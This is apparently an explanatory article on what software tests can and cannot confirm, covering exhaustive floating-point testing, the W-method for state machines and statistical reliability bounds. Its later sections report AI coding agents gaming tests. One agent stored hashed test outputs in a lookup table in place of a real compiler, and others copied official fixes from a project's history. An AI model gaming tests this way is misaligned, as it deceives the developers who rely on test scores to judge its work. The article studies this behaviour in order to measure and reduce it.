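Each new behaviour can break the requirement or repair it. After seeing only the first three behaviours, a tester cannot conclude that the program violates anonymity, because it might also print B for Dan, or even for Ann on another try. Seeing all four does not show that the program satisfies anonymity either, because it might next print C for Eve and never for anyone else. The same is true of any record in which some code has not yet appeared. A tester who had a complete list of patients and knew that the program was deterministic could settle the question with one run per patient.

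Secrecy can lead to the same difficulty when a program makes arbitrary choices. For example, a program might ignore the secret and print an arbitrary whole number, such as 5 when the secret is "cat" and 8 when it is "dog". This program leaks nothing, but it violates the simple rule that the output must be the same for every secret. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) therefore uses a weaker rule, *generalized noninterference*. In Clarkson and Schneider's version, for any two runs, the program must have a third possible run with the first run's secret inputs and the second run's public inputs and outputs. In this example, the program must also be able to print 8 when the secret is "cat".

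No finite set of runs refutes this rule, because the missing third run may be possible even if nobody has seen it. The rule is not a prohibition either, because removing behaviours can make a program violate it, which can never happen with a safety property. In another example from Clarkson and Schneider, a program holds a secret bit and chooses to print 0, 1 or the secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the program satisfies the rule. If a programmer removes the first two choices, the program always prints the secret, which violates the rule.

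Even the original program is not entirely safe. If it makes each of the three choices equally often, it prints the correct value of the secret bit two times out of three. The rule allows this because it restricts only which outputs are possible, not how likely they are.

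## When passing tests does confirm a requirement

A few billion tests can confirm that a logarithm function is right for every number it accepts. Three short tests can confirm that a lamp will respond correctly to its button forever, and 2,995 tests can give good evidence that a program fails less than once in a thousand uses. This is consistent with the proof that black-box tests never confirm a prohibition, because in each case the tester also has knowledge that the tests could not have provided.

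Torabi Dashti and Basin treat such knowledge as a set of systems. Let $A$ be the set of all systems that satisfy the tester's assumption, and $C_t$ the set of all systems that could have produced the test record $t$. The tests confirm a requirement $R$ under the assumption if

$$C_t \cap A \subseteq R$$

In words, every system that fits both the record and the assumption satisfies the requirement. Without an assumption, $A$ contains every system, including the chaos system, which fits any record. A useful assumption excludes the chaos system and leaves few enough others that passing tests can confirm the requirement.

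### Every input of a 32-bit function

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers. The 32-bit format has $2^{32}$ = 4,294,967,296 bit patterns, so a function of one such number has that many possible inputs. At a million tests a second, trying them all takes about 72 minutes.

Mathematical functions such as logarithms suit this kind of test because they have an exact standard of correctness. The true value almost always has infinitely many digits, so the computer has to round it. The *correctly rounded* result is the true value rounded only once. For example, the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693147..., so the correctly rounded result to three decimal places is 0.693.

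RLIBM, a project at Rutgers University, builds fast functions that give the correctly rounded result for every input. *Fast Trigonometric Functions using the RLIBM Approach* (2025) describes the basic method:

1. For each of the $2^{32}$ inputs, obtain the correctly rounded result from a trusted source, such as MPFR, a slower library that can calculate with as many digits as necessary.
2. Work out which more precise values would round to that result. In the decimal example, these are the values between 0.6925 and 0.6935.
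3. Find a formula whose value lies in the right interval for every input.

The formula is a polynomial. If the interval for an input $x$ runs from $l$ to $h$, the coefficients $C_0, C_1, \ldots, C_d$ have to satisfy

$$l \leq C_0 + C_1x + C_2x^2 + \cdots + C_dx^d \leq h$$

Each input adds a condition of this kind. In practice, RLIBM first converts the inputs to a much smaller range, where a short polynomial is accurate enough.

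*RLIBM-32* (2021) reports correctly rounded results on all 4.3 billion inputs for each of ten functions. Several functions in the widely used library glibc gave incorrectly rounded results for several million inputs, though the error may affect only the last digit. That is roughly one input in a thousand, so a tester who tried a hundred random inputs would probably have seen no errors.

To conclude from such a test that the function will always be right, the tester has to make these assumptions:

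- **Determinism.** The function makes no random or arbitrary choices. Otherwise, as with the one-bit multiplier, one trial per input is not enough.
- **No hidden state.** Nothing except the input affects the answer. Suppose a function counts its calls and gives wrong answers from call number 4,294,967,297 onwards. It is deterministic and passes the whole test, but every later answer is wrong. Peleska (2008), in a tutorial on testing, mentions the overflow of a counter as a hidden condition of this kind.
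- **Termination.** The function returns an answer for every input. A completed test confirms this by itself, given the other two assumptions. But if the function hangs on one input, the test never finishes.

If a program is not deterministic, testers sometimes assume that running it enough times on the same input will produce every answer it can give to that input. Torabi Dashti and Basin call this the *complete test assumption*. It is plausible if the program chooses fairly among its options, as if by tossing a coin. Tests cannot establish either this assumption or determinism, though a tester can sometimes establish determinism by reading the code.

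Hidden state can be easy to overlook. A processor's *rounding mode* determines, for instance, whether it rounds results to the nearest number it can represent or always upwards. An application can change this mode, and any function it calls then runs in the new mode without receiving it as an input. *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* describes a version of the GNU C library whose power function could crash for certain inputs if the processor was rounding upwards. A later version fixed the problem. Tests that use only the default mode cannot reveal such a crash.

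Early RLIBM functions also relied on one particular rounding mode. Park, Kim and Nagarakatte explain in *RLibm-MultiRound* (2025) that the library had to switch the processor to that mode before each calculation and switch it back afterwards. Their new version gives correct results in whichever standard mode the application has set, and is more than twice as fast. A tester who knows about the rounding mode can treat it as part of the input. *RLIBM-ALL* (2021) reports correct results for all 32-bit inputs in five rounding modes, about 21 billion combinations for each function.

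Exhaustive testing quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible inputs grows. Maddock (2016) wrote a test for Boost, a collection of C++ libraries, that goes through every 32-bit floating-point number to look for rounding errors. It takes half a day, so it is not part of the regular tests. A function of one 64-bit number, or of two 32-bit numbers, has $2^{64}$ possible inputs, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 585,000 years.

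This limit also affects CORE-MATH, another library of correctly rounded functions. According to *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Julia* (2025), it always gives the correct result for 32-bit functions of one number. For 64-bit functions and 32-bit functions of two numbers, it either gives the correct result or prints an error message if it encounters an unknown case that is exceptionally hard to round. In such a case, the true value is so close to the boundary between two possible results that the computer needs many extra digits to choose between them.

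### A lamp with two states

If a program has few enough states, a finite set of tests can confirm how it behaves on every input sequence, even when it keeps receiving inputs and so has infinitely many possible sequences. *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (Chow, 1978) gave a method, now known as the *W-method*, for constructing such tests. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) credits the method to both Chow and Vasilevskii, whose paper appeared in 1973.

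Take a lamp with a single button. The tester has two possible inputs: to press the button, or to look at the lamp. The lamp starts in the state Off and should work like this:

| State | Press | Look |
|---|---|---|
| Off | go to On | see "dark", stay in Off |
| On | go to Off | see "lit", stay in On |

The tester has a real lamp, cannot see its mechanism, and wants to know whether the lamp behaves exactly as the table describes. Assume that the mechanism is deterministic and has at most two states, and that the tester can return it to its starting state before each test.

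The W-method builds each test from three parts:

1. *Reach a state.* The empty sequence reaches Off, and a single press reaches On.
2. *Take a step.* From there, give either no input or one input.
3. *Identify the new state.* End with inputs that distinguish the states. For the lamp, one look is enough.

Let $V$ be the set of sequences that reach the states, $X^{\leq 1}$ the set of all sequences of at most one input, and $W$ the set of sequences that distinguish the states. The tests are

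$$V \cdot X^{\leq 1} \cdot W$$

The dot means that every sequence from one set is followed by every sequence from the next. For the lamp, this gives five different tests. Two of them are the beginnings of longer ones, so the tester needs only three:

| Test | Correct observations |
|---|---|
| look, look | dark, dark |
| press, look, look | lit, lit |
| press, press, look | dark |

Suppose the lamp passes. The starting state shows "dark", and the state after one press shows "lit". These must be two different states, and the mechanism has no others, so a tester can tell which state the lamp is in by whether it shows "dark" or "lit".

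It remains to check where each step leads:

- Looking at the dark lamp does not change its state, because a second look also shows "dark".
- Looking at the lit lamp does not change its state either, because a second look also shows "lit".
- A press in the starting state leads to the other state, because the next look shows "lit".
- A press in the other state leads back, because the next look shows "dark".

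The mechanism therefore matches every entry in the table. Since the table determines the response to every sequence of inputs, the lamp behaves correctly on all of them, including endless ones. So if somebody presses the button infinitely often, the lamp is lit infinitely often. No prefix can confirm or refute this liveness property, but three tests with eight inputs in total confirm it for this lamp.

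The final look is essential. The sequence "look, press, look, press" uses every entry in the table once, but a lamp that cannot be switched off would still pass, because the tester never looks after the second press. Chow calls a step to the wrong state a *transfer error* and shows that tests can miss such errors even if they use every step.

### A third state

Now suppose the bulb burns out the first time somebody switches the lamp off. The mechanism has a third state, Burnt out, in which the lamp stays dark whatever the tester does. This lamp also passes all three tests. It is dark after two presses, as it should be, but it is still dark after a third. The proof fails here because "dark" no longer identifies the starting state.

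To allow for $k$ extra states, the W-method puts up to $k+1$ inputs in the middle of each test instead of one:

$$V \cdot X^{\leq k+1} \cdot W$$

Kocsis and colleagues state that any machine with at most $k$ extra states that behaves differently from the specification fails at least one of these tests. The additional inputs are necessary because two states may look the same now and differ only later. For example, Off and Burnt out both show "dark", but after a press only Burnt out still does.

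Chow's proof groups together the states of the unknown machine that the tests cannot yet tell apart. If a group still contains states that behave differently, one more input before the final check splits at least one group. A passing machine has at least as many groups as the specification has states, so with $k$ extra states, $k$ more inputs are enough to separate all the states that differ. The argument for the two-state lamp then applies.

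For the lamp, one extra state raises the number of tests from three to six. One of the six is "press, press, press, look", which exposes the burnt-out bulb. Each further state doubles the number again, so the total is

$$3 \cdot 2^k$$

Allowing for 20 extra states takes 3,145,728 tests. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) gives a general bound for *Mealy machines*, which, like the lamp, respond to each input with an output. If the specification has $n$ states and $|X|$ possible inputs, and the tests allow for $k$ extra states, the number of tests grows at most in proportion to $n^2|X|^{k+1}$.

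A lamp that lights 1,000 times before it burns out has 2,001 states, one for each stage of its life. The number of tests needed to cover all lamps with that many states would have 603 digits. A tester could find this fault much more easily by pressing the button 2,001 times and then checking whether the lamp is lit, but a complete suite also has to find every other fault possible in a lamp with 2,001 states.

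The method is practical for small machines. Chow applied it by hand to parts of three real designs, assuming no extra states. A process control module with five states and four inputs needed 48 tests, averaging three inputs each. These tests revealed a subtle error that a test set covering every pair of consecutive steps could have missed. A graphics command language with seven states and 18 inputs needed about 400 tests, which revealed eight errors.

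Chow was checking designs against written specifications, and had to estimate the number of states in a correct design that nobody had yet seen. Later papers usually place the limit on the number of states in the machine under test. The theorem covers both cases because it gives conditions for two machines to be equivalent, regardless of which one is correct.

In either case, the limit must come from outside the tests, because a machine with enough states can pass any finite set of tests and fail afterwards. Chow relied on human judgment to estimate it. Peleska notes that a computer's hardware always sets a limit, but one far too large for practical tests of equivalence.

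The same limitation affects programs that learn a model of a black box from its responses. Kocsis and colleagues explain that such programs often use the W-method to check their current model. If the black box has more states than the test suite allows for, the model can pass the check and still be wrong.

### 2,995 tests without a failure

Most programs have too many inputs and states for either method. A tester can still learn something about how often such a program fails.

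Suppose that each use of the program has the same chance $p$ of failing, and that the tester draws $n$ tests independently from real use. The chance that all of them pass is

$$(1-p)^n$$

The larger $p$ is, the less likely this result becomes. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, statisticians often set the chance to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

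Here $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. For a failure rate of one in a thousand, the formula gives 2,994.2, so if 2,995 tests all pass, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the program fails less than once in a thousand uses.

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is very close to $-3$. This gives the simpler rule

$$p < \frac{3}{n}$$

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons for any $n$ above 30. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a certain complication can rule out only a risk above about 3 percent.

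The 95 percent describes the test method, not the program. About one in twenty programs with a failure rate of exactly one in a thousand uses would pass 2,995 tests. If a company tested only such programs, every program that passed would still have that failure rate. The conclusion can therefore be wrong, unlike one from an exhaustive test whose assumptions are true. It also concerns only the failure rate, not whether the program ever fails.

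The tests have to represent future use. Years of ordinary operation, for example, give little evidence about a maintenance mode that nobody used in that time. The tests also have to be independent of each other. Running the same test 2,995 times on a deterministic program gives no more information than running it once.

Each test must also reach a verdict in finite time. *Probably Safe or Live* (Katoen, Song and Zhang, 2014) describes statistical model checking, which estimates probabilities from sampled runs, as limited to safety properties. For example, a tester can count a finished backup as a pass but cannot score one that is still running.

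Katoen and colleagues also extend the distinction between safety and liveness to probabilities. "The probability that the machine ever delivers a beer is at most one half" is a safety property. If it is false, the probability of a beer within some finite number of steps is already above one half. "The probability is at least one half" is a liveness property, because a probability that is too low so far can still rise as the machine continues.

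### One failure in a billion hours

The same rule works with hours of operation in place of separate tests, if the failure rate stays constant. The XA/21 system had run for three million hours before its bug appeared, which supports an upper limit of about one such failure per million hours under similar conditions. For a hundred systems running all year, this limit still allows almost one failure a year among them.

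Life-critical systems such as aircraft controls may be limited to one failure in a billion hours. By the $3/n$ rule, showing this with 95 percent confidence takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli make this argument with a stricter example in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight, the average time to its first failure is more than a million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for one failure.

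Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, consider several ways to shorten the tests, including running them faster than real time. This can work for a program that seldom has to act. If the program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 16 days. But a flight control system typically handles at least ten inputs a second, so it has no such idle time to skip.

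Another approach is to repair the program after each failure and predict its future reliability from the improvement so far. Butler and Finelli apply such a model to a program from an earlier experiment, in which removing the first six bugs had reduced the chance of failure on an input to less than one in a thousand. Under the model, 23 bugs would have to be removed before the program met the flight requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, which happens to be the same figure as before.

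A third idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails independently on one input in a million, two versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers can make similar mistakes. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independent failures would produce.

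Testing whether versions fail independently raises the original difficulty again. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, testers would most likely see no shared failure in 100 years of testing. They might then assume that the versions are independent and calculate a reliability that is much too high.

A program may still be this reliable, but nobody can establish that by running it for a practical length of time. Littlewood similarly concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that people can scientifically justify only relatively modest levels of reliability. Butler and Finelli see an unappealing choice between accepting a weaker requirement and giving up the attempt to measure reliability by experiment.

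### Independence of the program and the tests

The $3/n$ rule also requires that the tests were not used in choosing or repairing the program. The expression $(1-p)^n$ is the chance that a given program passes tests drawn independently of it. If a programmer instead runs 2,995 tests, repairs the program whenever one fails, and stops only when they all pass, the final program is certain to pass them, whatever its failure rate on other inputs.

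An extreme example is a program that stores the 2,995 test inputs with their correct answers and returns 0 for everything else. It passes every test and may fail on almost every other input. The rule also fails if someone tries many programs and keeps one that passed.

This is easy to overlook because the tests may still be random, representative and independent of each other, even though they are not independent of the program. Butler and Finelli similarly say that a tester who wants to measure the final version by black-box testing must not correct it after the last failure. If the programmer does correct it, the simplest remedy is to draw 2,995 new tests and count again from zero.

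Exhaustive tests don't need to be independent of the code they test. RLIBM constructs its functions from the correct results for all $2^{32}$ inputs, so the functions depend entirely on the results they are tested against. This does no harm, because there are no untested inputs on which a function could be wrong.

Even if the lamp's designer knew all three tests and cared only about passing them, a mechanism that passes with at most two states must be correct. An incorrect mechanism needs at least a third state to pass. The tester therefore has to check the number of states in the finished mechanism, because a designer who aims only at the tests may add a state that lets an incorrect lamp pass.

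## A C compiler that memorized its tests

Developers often reward AI coding agents only for passing tests. A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands. A developer may give it a description of a program and a test suite, and let it revise the program until the tests pass. AI companies also use test results as the reward in *reinforcement learning*, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward.

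### Equal records, equal rewards

Suppose a developer tests a server with 1,000 requests and gives it a point for each answer that arrives within two seconds. The timeout turns "eventually" into a deadline. Here are four servers that an agent might write:

| Server | During the test | Afterwards | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | answers every request within a second | answers every request | 1,000 |
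| Hanging | answers every request within a second | stops answering after a million requests | 1,000 |
| Leaking | answers every request within a second | after a million requests, sends customers each other's data | 1,000 |
| Slow | takes three seconds over one request | answers every request | 999 |

The first three servers behave alike during the test, so they earn the same reward. In general, let $o_T(c)$ be the record that a test suite $T$ obtains from a program $c$, and let $r$ be the rule that turns a record into a reward. The reward is $R(c) = r(o_T(c))$, and therefore

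$$o_T(c) = o_T(c')\ \Rightarrow\ R(c) = R(c')$$

The hanging server violates "the server answers every request eventually", and the leaking server violates "the server never sends one customer's data to another". An optimizer, meaning any search or training method that looks for a high reward, has no basis for choosing the sound server over these two if the reward is its only information about them. The reward even favors the hanging server over the slow one, although of those two only the slow one answers every request.

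With two million requests the developer would catch both faults, but a server that hangs after three million would still get full marks.

### What breaks the tie

A search or a training run still ends with some program, so something other than the reward must decide between programs that earn the same. One such influence is what the model learned before. Suppose a model can write only three programs. At first it writes the hanging server 20 percent of the time, the sound server 10 percent, and a program that fails the tests 70 percent. A program earns 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each program $c$ has an adjustable number $\theta(c)$ ("theta of c"), and its probability $p(c)$ is proportional to $e^{\theta(c)}$. Training changes $\theta(c)$ at the rate

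$$p(c)\,\bigl(R(c) - \bar{R}\bigr)$$

where $\bar{R}$ ("R bar") is the average reward, here 0.3 at the start. The rate is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for the hanging server and 0.07 for the sound one. Both earn full reward, but the model writes the hanging server more often, so training strengthens it more. At the start it is twice as likely as the sound server. By the time the failing program's probability has dropped to 1 percent, it is about 14 times as likely.

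Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies such rich-get-richer effects. In a real model, the programs do not have separate adjustable numbers, and training on one also changes the chances of others, so the figure of 14 is not a forecast. Another toy model, in *Physics of RL*, suggests that with enough variety in the training tasks, reasoning about how to earn the reward can come to dominate even if the model rarely reasoned that way at first.

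A model's earlier training can also favour the better program. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a fluid-dynamics task on which a 134-line program got full marks without solving any equations on a grid. It evaluated exact solutions given in the task description and reported a required error measure as zero without calculating it. The three strongest models wrote real solvers of 477 to 1,560 lines. The tests didn't reward this, so the cause was probably the wording of the task or habits from earlier training.

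The effort of searching also affects which program the agent finds. A server that never releases the memory each request uses might hang after a million requests. Releasing the memory takes extra code, which the agent also has to get right, so a search that starts with simple programs will probably find the hanging server first.

Finally, a person can read the code and notice the missing release without sending a request. But Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) point out in *SpecBench* that on long tasks, coding agents write more code than any developer can review, so the test suite becomes the only check.

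### One lucky program in 1,000

Even a test suite that catches 99 percent of wrong programs offers little protection if an optimizer can try many of them. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 wrong programs, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of passing by luck. The probability that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.99^{1000} \approx 0.99996$$

or 99.996 percent. On average ten of them pass, and a developer who sees only a passing program cannot tell that 990 others failed.

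The $3/n$ rule fails for this reason when the tests have helped to choose the program. A program that fails once in a thousand uses has a 5 percent chance of passing 2,995 random tests. If a developer tests 1,000 such programs and wants the chance that any of them passes to be below 5 percent, each program's chance of passing has to be a thousand times smaller, which takes 9,899 tests. That is only about three times as many tests, but they give this protection only if the agent writes its programs without seeing the tests or their results, because an agent that can read the tests can write a program specifically to pass them.

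If some of the candidates are correct, the developer will want to know how likely a passing program is to be one of them. Let $p$ be the chance that a candidate is correct and $f$ the chance that a wrong one passes, and suppose that correct candidates always pass. The chance that any one candidate passes is $s = p + f(1-p)$. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that someone who draws $N$ candidates and picks one of the passing ones at random gets a correct program with probability

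$$\frac{p}{s}\,\bigl(1-(1-s)^N\bigr)$$

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one candidate passes, and it approaches 1 as $N$ grows. The fraction in front does not depend on $N$. If one candidate in a thousand is correct and 1 percent of the wrong ones pass, the result is 6.1 percent for 100 candidates and 9.1 percent for both 1,000 and a million.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), had already found this ceiling in experiments with HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They let models write programs until one passed the original tests, then checked that program with a much larger set of tests. If a wrong program did any harm, it was often best to stop after fewer than ten attempts. Problems that need many attempts tend to be harder, and a program that passes the tests for a harder problem is more likely to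 be wrong.

The two papers' findings can both be true because one measures how often wrong programs pass and the other how often passing programs are wrong. Iyengar reports that 31 percent of GPT-4o's wrong programs passed HumanEval's original tests, against 1.5 percent of those from Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models' passing programs are wrong more often. Suppose the weak model is right 10 percent of the time and the strong one 90 percent. At Iyengar's rates, wrong programs then make up 12 percent of the weak model's passing programs but only 3 percent of the strong model's, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs, even though tests catch a smaller share of them.

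### 97 percent and 0 percent

To measure how misleading a test score can be, Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI gave coding agents 30 programming tasks. These ranged from a JSON parser, whose reference solution has about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel, whose reference solution has 110,000. For each task, the agents received a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests, which they could run as often as they liked. The researchers then scored the finished programs on held-out tests, an average of 93 per task.

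The visible tests check one feature at a time, while most held-out tests combine several. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group the rows of a single table. A held-out test might join two tables, group the result by a column from one of them, and then filter the groups. The specification requires such combinations, and a reference solution for each task passes every test. If $s_{\text{val}}$ is the share of visible tests that a program passes and $s_{\text{test}}$ its share of held-out tests, the *reward hacking gap* is

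$$\Delta = s_{\text{val}} - s_{\text{test}}$$

The symbol $\Delta$ is a capital delta. A program that passes 90 percent of the visible tests and 60 percent of the held-out ones has a gap of 30 percentage points.

One task was to write a C compiler, which translates C programs into instructions that a processor can carry out. The agent was OpenAI's Codex, working under a search method called AIDE, which keeps a tree of program versions and selects them by their visible score. At one point Codex wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines. Later in the same search, it compiled and ran the visible test programs with GCC, an established compiler already on the machine, and stored their outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. Its own "compiler" then only had to recognize a test program by its *hash*, a short code calculated from the program's text, and produce instructions that printed the stored output.

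| Program | Lines | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real compiler | 7,900 | 53% | 43% |
| Lookup table | 2,900 | 97% | 0% |

AIDE's goal was to raise the visible score, so it chose the lookup table over the real compiler, which scored 44 points lower. A finished compiler would have scored at least as well as the table, but the search had found only an unfinished one.

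### Program size, model strength and wider tests

Larger tasks had larger gaps. With each tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution, the 90th percentile of the gap, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks with fewer than 10,000 lines and 100 points among those with more than 25,000. But size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation ($R^2 = 0.21$), and only eight tasks were in the largest group. Some small tasks were hard, and some large ones were easy to divide into parts.

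Zhao and colleagues measured a model's strength by its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though none had a gap of zero. Nearly all the difference came from the held-out tests, because weak and strong models alike scored close to 100 percent on the visible ones. A developer could not have used the visible scores to tell weak models from strong ones.

The search method made less difference than the model. Anthropic's Claude Code had a gap of 43 to 48 points under all three methods. Codex had its largest gap under a method that always keeps the version with the best visible score, but OpenCode, an agent that can run various models, had its largest under AIDE. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

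An earlier version of the study found a clearer effect of search length. Agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors, and saw only how fast each program ran by itself. The researchers also measured whether each program sped up the training of a complete AI model. The share of tasks where the program ran faster by itself but did not speed up training rose from 26.4 percent after 10 steps to 57.8 percent after 100.

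The same experiments tested whether a model can review its own code. Whenever its visible score improved, the agent checked the history of its changes for signs that it was exploiting the measure. On the graphics programs, these reviews reduced the share of all runs that improved only on the visible measure from 78.5 to 59.1 percent. On scheduling and packing tasks, the share rose from 44.1 to 64.8 percent. The reviews did not change the reward, so the agent had the same incentive afterward.

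Zhao and colleagues tested one remedy, which was to add tests of combined features to the visible suite. They left the held-out suite unchanged. On a database task, the average gap fell from 35 points to 9, but the task has only 11 held-out tests, so this amounts to about three more tests passed. On the C compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it hardly changed. They conclude that wider tests help an agent that can combine the features but had no incentive to, and that they can backfire if the combinations are too hard for it.

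### A compiler that accepts too much

By contrast, in early 2026 a team of 16 agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler of about 100,000 lines that can build the Linux operating system. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Anthropic set up the project, which took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. Carlini worked mostly on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. Carlini writes that the tests had to be nearly perfect, or Claude would "solve the wrong problem".

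Zhao and colleagues ran this compiler on the tests for their own C compiler task, although the agents had not developed it for that task. It passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the held-out ones. On valid programs that combine several features, it passed more than 97 percent. Most of its failures were on 61 held-out tests that contain invalid programs, which a compiler should reject. For example, it accepted programs that pass three numbers to a function that takes two, declare the same variable twice in the same scope, or try to leave a loop outside any loop.

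"The compiler never accepts an invalid program" is a prohibition, and accepting a single invalid program refutes it. No number of valid programs can. One of the main test suites for Claude's compiler was GCC's "torture" suite, a large collection of programs that have caused problems for compilers in the past. According to GCC's *C Language Testsuites*, the torture tests for compiling and running contain programs that should work. GCC keeps programs that should not compile in a different directory. According to Anthropic's *Claude's C Compiler*, the project's own end-to-end tests compile a program, run it and compare the output with a stored answer. A compiler cannot pass a test in this format by rejecting the program.

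A suite of valid programs even gives an agent a reason to leave out checks, because a compiler loses a point if a faulty check rejects a valid program but loses nothing if it has no checks.

Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), written by an experienced compiler writer, independently found the same weakness and offers another explanation. A model learns C mostly from published code, which compiles, so its training data contains few examples of the errors that a compiler must report. Both explanations may hold, because the tests could not distinguish compilers with these checks from compilers without them, and the training data may have made the model more likely to leave the checks out. Adding the missing tests and running the agents again would show how much the tests alone can change. This would take many tests. Shape of Code's *C compiler conformance testing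 with ChatGPT assistance* (2024) estimates that the C standard contains more than 300 rules whose violation a compiler must report, and each rule needs at least one test.

Zhao and colleagues say the compiler was built under continuous human supervision and entirely against the torture suite, all of which it passes. Carlini reports that the agents worked without active human intervention, used several test suites as well as real projects, and reached 99 percent on the torture suite. This discrepancy matters little for the invalid programs, because real projects are valid too. But 150 of the 299 held-out tests come from the torture suite, so they were not new to this compiler. If it passed all 150, it passed 99 of the other 149, or 66 percent. The compiler's 14.5-point gap arises because the two suites check different things, not because it was fitted to the "visible" tests, which the agents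 had not worked towards.

Regehr (2026) tested the compiler on valid, random C programs generated by two tools, YARPGen and Csmith. In an earlier trial, the compiler had mistranslated 5 of 101 YARPGen programs and 14 of 101 Csmith programs. Regehr ran YARPGen and gave each error to Codex to repair. After 11 repairs, he found no more errors in about 200,000 new YARPGen programs, and then none in about 200,000 Csmith programs. The Csmith run is the better evidence, since none of its programs had guided the repairs. By the $3/n$ rule, it supports an error rate below 1.5 in 100,000 on programs of that kind. Regehr notes that the compiler could easily have been too specialized for its original tests to be repaired, but it was not.

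People who examined the compiler also found problems that its tests did not reveal. The compiler contains code for an optimization that avoids repeating a calculation, but Shape of Code looked at the instructions it produced for a few examples and found the optimization in none of them. Programs give the same output with or without the optimization, so a test that compares outputs cannot detect that it is missing. Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, judges from the code that the agents followed standard textbook designs but in places worked towards passing tests instead of building general solutions. One of Lattner's examples is that the compiler appears not to read the system's header files, which declare standard functions, and instead has the parts needed for its tests written into it. Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, still considers the project a milestone.

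### Cheating or failing

In their case studies, Zhao and colleagues sorted a sample of the programs by hand and found that deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. Far more often, the agent had built features that did not work together or had missed unusual cases. These results do not support their claim that any positive gap reflects an agent gaming the visible tests.

One of the databases passed all of its visible tests but only 35 percent of the held-out ones. The agent had written separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. Each part worked alone, but the grouping code could not find columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate. A programmer who had never seen the tests could make the same mistake.

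Some gap is to be expected even without any influence from the tests, because a test that combines features is harder to pass. Suppose each feature of a program works 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. The program passes 95 percent of the single-feature tests. If a held-out test uses four features, the program passes

$$0.95^4 \approx 0.81$$

or 81 percent of them, and has a gap of 14 points. With ten features per test the gap would be 35 points. This may also be part of the reason why larger systems had larger gaps.

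The gap therefore reflects both gaming and incompetence. A third set of tests, covering single features and unseen by the agent, could help separate the two. The lookup table would fail these tests as well, because it recognizes only the exact programs it has stored, while the database would probably pass most of them. Stronger models had smaller gaps even though they should be better at finding exploits, which also suggests that the gap mainly measures skill.

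Counting deliberate exploits requires looking at what the agent did as well as at its score. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* for 3,810 attempts that had passed their tests. They counted a violation only if the record showed that the agent had knowingly used a specific trick that affected, or was meant to affect, the grade. Language models made these judgments. Two of the researchers also labelled 39 attempts by hand, and the models gave the same verdicts on the 31 where the two researchers agreed.

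On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, Luo and colleagues found violations on 73 percent of the tasks that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed and on 11 percent of those that its successor, Fable 5.1, passed. For OpenAI's models, the rate fell from 68 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to zero with GPT-6 Astra. The agent had often found the official repair in the project's stored history. The researchers warn that the set-ups differed between models, so these numbers do not measure the models alone. Still, the results show that deliberate exploits can be common on one set of tasks and rare on another, and need not increase as models improve.

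### Held-out tests are finite too

If Zhao and colleagues' method were applied to the hanging server with a held-out suite of 10,000 requests, the server would pass every test in both suites and have a gap of zero. They acknowledge that a small gap does not prove a program correct, because the held-out suite is also finite.

Held-out suites do accept wrong programs in practice. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a program for a puzzle about removing neighbouring pairs of numbers from a list. The program passed every test in the benchmark but gave a wrong answer on an input that an AI system generated to find such errors. Tests can also reject correct work. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* reports 28 defects in its own grading, found while the suite that included the fluid-dynamics task was being prepared and checked. Of these, 24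 denied credit to valid work and two gave credit for invalid work.

Held-out tests also lose their value if developers use them to make choices. A developer who picks the program with the best held-out score from 1,000 candidates needs new tests to get an unbiased score for it, even if no agent ever saw the original tests.

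## What coding agents do when the tests fall short of the request

When a wrong program could pass the tests, an agent may still write a correct one. Researchers have found that agents write the wrong program in anywhere from less than 1 percent to more than 90 percent of runs, depending on the model, the task and the instructions.

### A table library and its demo

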